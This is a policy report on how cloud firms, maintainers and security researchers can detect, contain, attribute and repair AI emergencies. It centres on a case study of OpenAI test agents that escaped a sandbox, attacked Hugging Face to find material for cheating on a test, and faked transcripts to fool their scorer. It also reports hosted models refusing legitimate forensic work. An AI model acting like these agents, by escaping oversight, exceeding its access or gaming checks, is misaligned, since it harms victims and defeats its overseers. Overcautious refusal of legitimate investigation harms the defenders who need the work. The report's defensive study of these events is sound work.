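# What non-state actors can do in a fast-moving AI emergency

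## AI emergencies and the people who can act outside governments and labs

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, and a delay of hours or days changes the outcome. The system may have escaped its operators' control, or its operators may be using it to attack someone. Governments and AI developers are the obvious responders, and most planning so far is for them. But non-state actors, meaning here any person or organisation that is neither a government body nor the developer of the AI system involved, have much of the equipment, expertise and information that a response needs. Cloud companies own many of the computers on which AI systems run, volunteers maintain much of the software that such a system might attack, and security firms often notice an intrusion before any government does.

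An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. Whoever holds the file can run the model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Developers keep the weights of many leading models on servers they control, so they can cut off a user or switch the model off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Weights that have got out cannot be "unreleased" (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*). An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take many steps by itself, such as running code or using websites. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or system, and withdrawing one is often the quickest way to shut an agent out.

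AI agents are a large part of why hours matter in an emergency. *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, a blog post by the data-security vendor Cohesity, reports that in July 2026 an agent took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before responders caught up. That is an average of about one action every 22 seconds.

### Three kinds of emergency

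Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Other definitions are stricter. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, uses the term for failures of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...".

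*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no common definition of loss of control that a policymaker could act on. It instead took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and sorted them into three bands by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but stay below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

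Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, though it only roughly measures how hard something is to stop. The bands still help show where outsiders fit. An engineer at a cloud company who notices a strange workload cannot tell which band it will end up in, so a low threshold ("they cannot promptly stop it") suits that engineer better than one that only a catastrophe would meet.

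In deliberate misuse, the AI system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign to steal data from technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, which the developer Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by themselves. The human adversary directing such agents has accounts and money, and can start again after being blocked. The developer can at least cut off the attacker's access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model that the attacker has downloaded. In that case, stopping the attack falls to whoever runs the machines and networks it passes through.

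An emergency can also begin with a discovery, before anyone has been harmed. An AI system might find a flaw in software that millions of computers run, or people might learn that AI tools can now exploit a known flaw easily and everywhere. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a proposal posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a similar case, in which a developer's model may have produced a new, working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Switching off the model doesn't fix the flaw, and other models or people may find it too. Only a repair ends the danger, and until it is out, publicity helps attackers as well as defenders. Yet the proposal divides the work among the lab, an independent evaluator, government officials and oversight bodies. It treats the maintainers of the affected software, who would have to write the repair, as people whom officials may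 decide to inform.

Real events will fall into more than one of these categories. In one of the scenarios that Wasil and colleagues describe, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model to misuse it, then loses control of it. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue agent in a data centre that spreads malware through many undiscovered flaws. Terminating the agent would leave all of those flaws unfixed. The distinction is still worth keeping because it helps a responder identify what would end the harm.

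### The five tasks and the three tests

A response to an AI emergency consists of five tasks: detection, containment, attribution, warning and repair. Containment means stopping an ongoing harm, or keeping it from spreading, before anyone fully understands its cause. Attribution means identifying the system and operator behind an activity. Non-state actors can do part of each task.

| Task | Who can do it outside governments and developers | What they have to work with |
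|---|---|---|
| Detect | Cloud operators, code hosts, security firms, maintainers, organisations that use AI systems | Logs, odd traffic or spending, suspicious code contributions |
| Contain | Cloud and data-centre operators, platforms, network operators, payment firms | Control over servers, accounts, connections and payments |
| Attribute | Security researchers, together with the companies that hold the records | Malware samples, account histories, network data |
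| Warn | Security researchers, maintainers, journalists | Private reports, public advisories, news stories |
| Repair | Open-source maintainers, software vendors, operators of the affected systems | Patches, reverted code, new credentials, backups |

Funders are not in the table because they do none of these tasks themselves. They can pay the people who do, if they release the money quickly enough.

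Detection by outsiders matters most where the developer cannot see how its model is being used. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 rests on research findings alone, Level 2 can rest on isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different deployments. A developer can look for such patterns among the customers on its own servers, but no one can see all the deployments of an open-weight model, so the evidence has to come from the scattered organisations that run it. Attribution is also difficult because an agent's record of what it did may be wrong, through error or because someone has compromised it. Cohesity notes that such an account "is not evidence by itself", so investigators need logs that the agent could not have written.

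Gruetzemacher uses a sequence that follows the standard cycle for computer security incidents, from detection and verification through containment and "threat neutralization" to recovery. It has no separate step for warning, which is natural in a plan for whoever commands the response. But a warning is often the most useful thing that people without that authority can offer. For software flaws, the established way to give one is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the party able to fix the flaw before telling the public, with an agreed date for publication.

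Whether an outsider should attempt any of this depends on whether they can do it within hours to days, whether it is lawful, and whether it is likely to help.

The time counted in the first test includes the phone calls and legal sign-off, which may take far longer than the technical step. Lawfulness depends on the authority the actor already has over its own systems and under its own contracts. Some actions would be quick and perhaps effective but could still be unlawful. The standard example is the hack back, which means entering or damaging someone else's computer to stop an attack coming from it.

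How much an action is likely to help is the hardest of the three to judge, because the action can also do harm. For governments, Gruetzemacher suggests a rule of thumb that the damage needed to justify a given level of containment should be about as large as the damage the containment would do. The same reasoning applies on a small scale. A cloud operator who suspends the wrong customer causes an outage without stopping the attacker, and even suspending the right one may only push the attacker to another provider.

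### Whom the preparedness literature addresses

People who write about preparing for AI emergencies mostly write for officials. In an early example from 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three threats: runaway AI research inside a developer, the theft of a model's weights, and an openly released model that helps people make biological weapons. They say that if the government saw signs of runaway research, it should, within 48 hours, halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. For stolen or released weights, they see few options after the fact and focus on prevention. All ten of their recommendations are for the government. Cloud companies appear as "compute providers" whose phone numbers officials should have. A copied model still needs computers to run on, but none of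 the recommendations gives the owners of those computers a task.

Somani and colleagues found that industry safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection depends on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Their summary lists twelve recommendations, all of which include governments or developers among those who should act. Researchers and "other stakeholders" share in four, which involve work done outside an emergency, such as agreeing on definitions, improving benchmarks, and studying containment and alignment.

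The Apollo playbook is for "decision- and policymakers", and its main practical advice is to set limits beforehand on where an organisation deploys an AI system, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Non-state actors can apply these limits too, including a bank or hospital that runs another company's model, but the limits are preventive. Emergency response plans are one item in a list of governance measures, and Stix and colleagues place a comprehensive treatment of those measures outside their scope. Their own argument suggests that response plans deserve more attention. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have so much access and capability that a single malfunction could set off a loss of control, and they doubt that anyone could guarantee in advance that no such malfunction will happen.

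The pattern holds well beyond these three. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) deals with what the Chinese state should prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tabletop exercise about a rogue AI in which the players represented a committee of the US National Security Council. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index published in November, scores emergency response largely from official plans, exercise reports and government notices, so the work of a volunteer who patches a critical flaw overnight would barely count.

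Two works from 2026 go further. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that no single actor has authority over every domain a crisis would touch. Mengesha therefore proposes that developers, agencies, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure file "if-then" plans in advance in a public authority's registry. Each plan would state the threshold for acting, the action and the resources behind it, and a firm might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its threshold was reached. Mengesha lists civil society among the relevant actors but not among those who would file. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, write for business and civil society and find roles for insurers, large purchasers, unions and philanthropies. Most of those roles, such as putting safety criteria into procurement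 or retraining workers, take months or years, but the escalation routes they recommend to cloud providers would help on the first night of an emergency.

### Where regaining control is costly, and where it is impossible

Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed account of how to respond to a loss of control, based on the two cases in the definition quoted above. When regaining control would be extremely costly, the response is containment, then neutralisation, then recovery. No response plan applies if regaining control would be impossible, so only work done beforehand is useful in that case.

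Containment in this framework targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI system needs to survive and spread. Gruetzemacher grades the measures by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility and include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Class 1 measures shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cut network connections. Class 2 involves turning off power and production across wide areas and accepting catastrophic harm to the people who depend on them, in order to avert something worse.

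How to apply these measures depends on the cause of the incident. Accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, calls for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. An adversarial system, which works against its overseers, calls for deliberate escalation, with each step held until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Relaxing containment too early would let the threat return. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the restrictions lift.

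Gruetzemacher doubts that outsiders could do much of this, arguing that without significant regulation, developers are "the only parties" likely to stop a truly adversarial incident before it outgrows Class 0. This is plausible for a system that begins to misbehave inside its developer's own data centre, since the developer sees the evidence first and can shut the system down. The claim is much weaker for an open-weight model running on rented servers, where the cloud operator, not the developer, can shut it down. The framework also covers only catastrophic loss of control, and barely addresses a criminal using an agent or a flaw in a common library. Class 1 measures assume that the authorities can reach the infrastructure in question, but much of it belongs to private companies, whose staff would have to carry out the order or decide what to do before one arrives. Gruetzemacher reserves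 Class 2 measures, by contrast, for the highest level of political authority.

For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher proposes two forms of resilience. The first changes physical conditions so that a hopeless scenario becomes only a very expensive one. Robots could have hardware that requires periodic cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure, and large power plants could keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. The second makes containment survivable, through reserves of food and medicine and spare power capacity, so that leaders dare to order it. Companies, engineers and funders can contribute to both, but the work takes years and has to start before an emergency.

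During an emergency, nobody is likely to know whether control can still be regained, and Gruetzemacher does not address detection and verification. Even so, it makes sense for an outsider who can take a modest, reversible action, such as suspending a server, to act as though control can be regained, because the hours matter if that is true and the action changes nothing if it is not. This argument does not extend to drastic measures, because the alarm may be false, and early on that may well be the most likely explanation.

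## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was detected, contained and traced

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the closed test environment through flaws in the surrounding software. They targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material to help them cheat on the test. No person directed the attack, and OpenAI did not learn of it for nine days. The incident fits the low threshold for loss of control because OpenAI was unaware of the attack and so could not stop it promptly.

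*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a shared, unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### From break-in to shutdown

Most of the dates below come from *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, and from a later technical report by OpenAI. The right-hand column measures time from when the agents first got data out of one of the production machines that run Hugging Face's live service.

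| Date (UTC) | Event | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | 2 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract data from a production machine | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were | 5 days |
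| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | 6 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | The two companies find that their evidence matches | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its role | 10 days |
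| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down | 12 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 days |

Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. Cohesity's figure of four and a half days covers the whole campaign, including two days when the agents worked from a machine outside Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure.

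OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. Its message of 17 July was a customer's enquiry. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the message to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's own report gives 17 July.) The alert on 19 July came almost six days after the last action at Hugging Face and was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff took five and a half hours to start stopping the runs, and their investigation of this second attack led them to the one on Hugging Face.

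Switching off the models took longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July it had shut down all workloads of the research model family behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since found. So a cooperative developer that held all the weights still needed nine days after it knew the cause to find every running version.

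OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents before they reached anyone else. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found agents using an internal service as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of that service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

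Gruetzemacher's view that only developers are likely to stop an adversarial incident early depends on the developer seeing the evidence first and acting on it. OpenAI did see it first, two weeks before the break-in, but treated it as a problem with one service. It has since tightened its rules. Its monitors now read the models' written reasoning and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. If the staff who are paged cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, at least nine days before the alert that led it to discover what had happened.

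### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the model separated likely signs of an attack from routine alerts, and the correlation between those signs revealed the intrusion. But the agents had broken in on a Saturday, and the alarm was slow to reach a person.

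Accounts of the reason differ. The IT company noze says in its summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that several layers of the security system produced signals that were never combined while the attack was running. Hatagale argues in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the system did combine the signals but failed to raise the alert's priority and page the on-call team. Hatagale's version fits better with the post of 16 July and with the remedy, which was to make sure that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

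Hugging Face wrote that Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, its staff cut the agents off within about 14 hours of noticing them, after nearly two days without interference. The company's software flagged the attack quickly enough, but most of the lost time fell between that first flag and a human decision.

Cutting network access stopped the agents from sending commands, but what they had planted was still there and the credentials they had stolen still worked. The agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so, as Hatagale notes, deleting the programs alone would not have stopped them. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters. It replaced the affected credentials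 and began replacing many others as a precaution.

Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from the hacking test across the machines, and staff struggled to tell it from genuine rootkits (malicious programs that hide deep inside a system). If they had any doubt about a machine, they rebuilt it from a clean copy. In a postmortem published with input from Hugging Face, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists mass replacement of credentials and "immutable infrastructure" (replacing machines instead of repairing them) among the measures that worked.

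Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face recovered only about half as many actions from that day as from the day before. The attack was therefore already past its peak when the company cut it off on Monday 13 July. It was still dangerous, because agents had copied private source code in the first hour of that Monday and held credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. If Hugging Face had not cut them off and issued new credentials, they or later agents could have continued, because OpenAI's test runs went on until 19 July.

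Three days after cutting access, Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It had also reported the intrusion to the police and brought in outside forensic specialists, but it did not yet know whether the agents had reached customer data. By 27 July it could say that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and some records of search queries. Waiting for that answer would have delayed the advice by eleven days. Publishing early could do little harm, since replacing a token unnecessarily is a small chore.

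### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

The record of the attack came largely from a machine outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over an application on a rented server and used it as their base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the 27 July timeline, in which Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". It then matched these against its own logs, particularly those from the machines that process datasets and the interface through which other programs use the site.

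"Counter-intervention" could mean several things, because Hugging Face does not say in the summary whether it fetched the logs itself or received them from the cloud company or that company's customer. Fetching them would be ordinary cooperation if the owner consented, but would come close to a hack back otherwise.

Without the outside logs, Hugging Face would have missed most of the agents' preparation, including where the tools came from. Its animated replay gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 clusters. According to the daily counts in noze's summary, 4,914 of those actions (28 percent) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got anything out of a production machine, so Hugging Face's own logs can have shown little of them.

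There were too many actions to read by hand, so Hugging Face ran AI analysis agents over the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Finding the stolen secrets was harder, because the attackers had split, scrambled and compressed much of their data. Once investigators worked out the key to the scrambled data, they recovered about four times as many secrets as a plain search of the logs had found, and could tell which further credentials to replace. Hatagale adds that the attackers' agents had leaked the key across their own logs.

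### When the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models accessed over the internet. The investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hatagale reports that they refused much of the work because the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

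The problem is hard to fix by changing the filter, because an investigator who asks what a piece of malicious code does submits the same code as an attacker who wants to improve it. A provider can tell them apart if it knows who the customer is, but checking takes time that a company in the middle of an intrusion can't spare. An attacker can take as long as it likes beforehand to look for a way around the safeguards or choose a model that has none.

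Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It ran a quantised version, compressed to need less memory, on its own machines, so no provider could block the work, and the attackers' data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company. Hugging Face used the model to decode and analyse the evidence, which helped to show which credentials were at risk. The company contained the attack by cutting access, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, overstates the model's part by crediting it with helping to contain the attack.

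This open-weight model was useful to Hugging Face because no outside party controlled it. The same lack of control makes open-weight models dangerous in an attacker's hands, and on 16 July Hugging Face still thought that the attacker itself might be running on an unrestricted one.

Hugging Face said that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned, and that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. So far, providers have changed other things. OpenAI's report plans changes to the company's research infrastructure, monitoring, training and incident response, but none that would give outside investigators easier access to hosted models. For now, defenders have to solve the problem themselves. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and noze recommends naming it in the response plan and testing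 it. This is sound advice for a company that already has the hardware and people who know how to run large models. A hospital or a small software project would probably need someone else to run the model, and would have to arrange that in advance.

### Modal and JFrog

The agents used a server at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, as their base. One of Modal's customers had put a hacking-test application online without requiring a login, and the agents took control of the container, the isolated space in which it ran. Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". There is no reason to doubt this, so a provider's security can hold even while one of its machines is used as a base to attack somebody else.

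Modal or its customer had about two days to interrupt the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows Hugging Face in dating the first recovered command run with full control of the outside server to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code that the agents ran there to 08:30. Either way, the agents held the server for at least 44 hours before they got data out of Hugging Face. Suspending the server would have taken one customer's exposed test application offline, a minor loss even if the alarm had been false.

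It might only have delayed the agents, because they also relayed traffic through public web services, stored files in an account on another platform, and switched channels when one stopped working. Even a delay could have been useful, though. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and rebuilding a base for a day or two would have left those agents little time for Hugging Face.

The internal service that the agents had exploited was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July and later disclosed the others its investigation found. The two companies worked together to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. In a post of 28 July, Willison (2026) counts eight separate flaws for which JFrog's notes for a new release credit OpenAI staff, so the release was out within 22 days of the first report.

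By then the attack on Hugging Face was long over. The patches protect the other organisations that run Artifactory on their own servers, if they install them. But patching has limits when an agent keeps searching for flaws. In early July OpenAI handled a software flaw as a company should, blocking it and reporting it to the maker within about a day. It then restarted the tests and the agents found another flaw, so only stopping the runs would have ended the danger.

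### How the evidence matched

On 16 July Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the attacker had done but nothing certain about its identity. Three days later OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face.

While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's security team found that the agents had stored tools and stolen data in a single account on the platform of another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The team set out to preserve the files and remove them from public view. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and told Hugging Face, so that Hugging Face could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

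A credential match alone is weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their first credentials on public web pages, where any other intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, and the account tied the stolen files to the same operation. All three findings together are hard to explain innocently.

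The companies might have worked this out sooner. When they were in contact on 17 July, OpenAI asked about its own data, not about the attacker. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and had sent OpenAI a list of the names and accounts in its evidence, OpenAI could have recognised its own machine that day. In the meantime, on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems. It seems sensible for victims in a similar position to share such a list privately with every AI developer and cloud company that contacts them, even one that only asks as a customer.

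### Which steps would work against a hidden attacker

The agents made some effort to avoid notice, scrambling their data and sending it through well-known public services that rarely look suspicious. But they were also noisy, and most of their 17,600 actions failed. They did little deliberate damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that they had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. A human criminal, or an agent with a different goal, might have worked slowly and erased the logs before leaving.

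Rebuilding machines and replacing credentials would hold up best, because both work even when defenders don't fully understand the attack. Hugging Face's rule of rebuilding in cases of doubt also helps against an attacker who hides. But Hugging Face rebuilt only about a third of its infrastructure, and a more careful intruder might have been hiding in the rest. New credentials also help little if the attacker can read them from a machine that nobody has cleaned.

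Detection is much less certain. Thousands of failed attempts set off alarms but also hid the few that succeeded. A patient attacker would leave the software far fewer events to correlate, and even this noisy attack continued inside Hugging Face for more than two days before anyone cut it off. The public warning would still help users, but it would also give an intruder with an undiscovered foothold reason to lie low.

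The reconstruction depended on the agents' carelessness, since they left logs on their base and leaked the key to their own data. The security firm HiddenLayer, which examined files the agents had left in public repositories, points out that both companies' accounts are reconstructions from what the intrusion left in logging systems. Such traces can be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, by substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. The faking was small in scale and meant to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding, and an investigator would do better to rely on records the attacker cannot reach. Hugging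 Face had some such records, including network traffic logs that ruled out bulk copying from one internal database the agents had read.

If a criminal had been running the agents on an open-weight model, attribution would probably have failed. It depended on the agents reusing one storage account and leaving the name of their operator's server in Hugging Face's evidence, and on the developer investigating and making contact. A criminal would not have called Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and no developer would have had logs to compare. Hugging Face could still have cut the connection and rebuilt its machines, as it did before it knew whose agents they were, but nobody would have switched the agents off.

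## What the law lets private parties do

What a private party may legally do in an emergency depends mostly on ownership and consent, and much less on how dangerous the attacker is. Hugging Face could cut off the agents' network access and replace its own credentials without anyone's permission because it owned the systems. But fetching logs from the agents' base at Modal without the consent of Modal or its customer could have broken US computer-crime law.

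### Defending one's own systems

The owner of a system can block traffic, isolate machines and delete an intruder's files without any special legal power. Reading the traffic is more restricted, because the US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting other people's communications, with an exception for service providers protecting their own rights or property. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act" below) more broadly permits a private company to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes and run "defensive measures" on them, even where other laws would forbid it. The company may do the same on someone else's systems with their written consent, so a victim can bring in outside help quickly.

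The definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented. A company can therefore feed false data to an intruding agent on its own machines, but it cannot send back code meant to crash the computer the agent came from.

British and EU companies have much the same freedom on their own machines. Their main constraint is data-protection law, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to process the personal data in logs.

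### Suspending a customer

A cloud company or platform may suspend a customer if its contract allows it, and cloud contracts usually do when an account threatens others. If the contract didn't allow the suspension, the customer can sue for breach, and a retailer that lost a day's service might claim large losses. Standard terms usually cap the damages, but courts in many US states will not enforce a cap if the company was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a cap in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

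Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may also protect American providers. It covers a provider that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable, and one that gives others the technical means to do so. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied the second protection to a security firm whose product blocked another company's software as malware. The same court declined to apply it in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), where the plaintiff alleged that Malwarebytes had blocked its software to hurt a competitor. Neither case involved switching off a customer's server, so a provider is safer relying on its contract.

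In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give a customer reasons for a suspension. The reasons are due only by the time the suspension takes effect, so this requirement need not delay it.

### Disclosing customer data when a life is in danger

Cloud companies often hold the records that would identify an AI agent's operator. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the content their customers store. It also bars them from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Under an emergency exception in Section 2702, a provider may disclose both content and records to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The provider does not need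 a court order, and it may refuse to disclose.

An agent interfering with hospital equipment would probably qualify for this exception. The July attack would not have, because the agents took code and credentials but put nobody in physical danger. Other exceptions cover some of the remaining cases. A provider may disclose data with the customer's consent, or as needed to protect its own rights or property.

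The limits on sharing records, such as names and connection logs, apply only to sharing with government. A cloud company could therefore tell a victim like Hugging Face who had rented a particular server, if the company's privacy promises and other laws allow it. This means a victim can sometimes get these records more easily than the police can.

Emergency disclosure can take less than an hour, and criminals have exploited that speed. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who sent emergency requests while posing as police. An AI agent could forge such a request too, so providers should verify requests by calling the agency on a number they already have.

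Under article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. UK data-protection law permits disclosure that is necessary to protect someone's life, but does not generally require it.

### Sharing threat information

Companies can usually warn each other without sharing anyone's private data. The 2015 Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", which include malicious server addresses, malware samples and descriptions of what an attacker stole. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To keep the protection when sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The server names and account details that Hugging Face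 might have sent OpenAI on 17 July are the kind of information the Act covers.

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December. It has lapsed twice before, once during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

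If CISA 2015 lapsed, companies could still legally share cyber threat information, but they would lose the Act's shield against lawsuits. Their lawyers would want to check each disclosure, which could use up the hours when a warning is most useful. Industry groups and federal officials have warned that companies would share less (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Anything a company shares before the Act expires stays protected afterwards. For emergencies after that date, companies would do well to sign sharing agreements that don't depend on the Act.

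The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets security rules for important sectors, requires member states to let companies exchange such information voluntarily. It does not give the companies comparable immunity from lawsuits.

### Court orders to seize domains and servers

A private party that the law bars from accessing an attacker's server can ask a judge to order someone else to act. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The claimant must show, with sworn evidence, that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could be heard. It must normally also post security to cover the losses of anyone the court wrongly restrains. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it.

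Microsoft used this procedure against the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent large volumes of spam. On 22 February 2010 it sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, and the judge granted the order the same day. Verisign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, then cut off 277 domains that the botnet's operators used to send commands. Microsoft announced the action within three days. In September a magistrate judge recommended giving the company the domains permanently.

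The order took a day, but the investigation behind it had taken months. The order didn't stop the infected computers from passing commands directly to one another, so Microsoft had to disrupt that traffic by technical means. Courts can also authorize the seizure of physical servers. In 2011 US marshals seized servers used by the Rustock botnet, in a case that Microsoft had based partly on trademark law.

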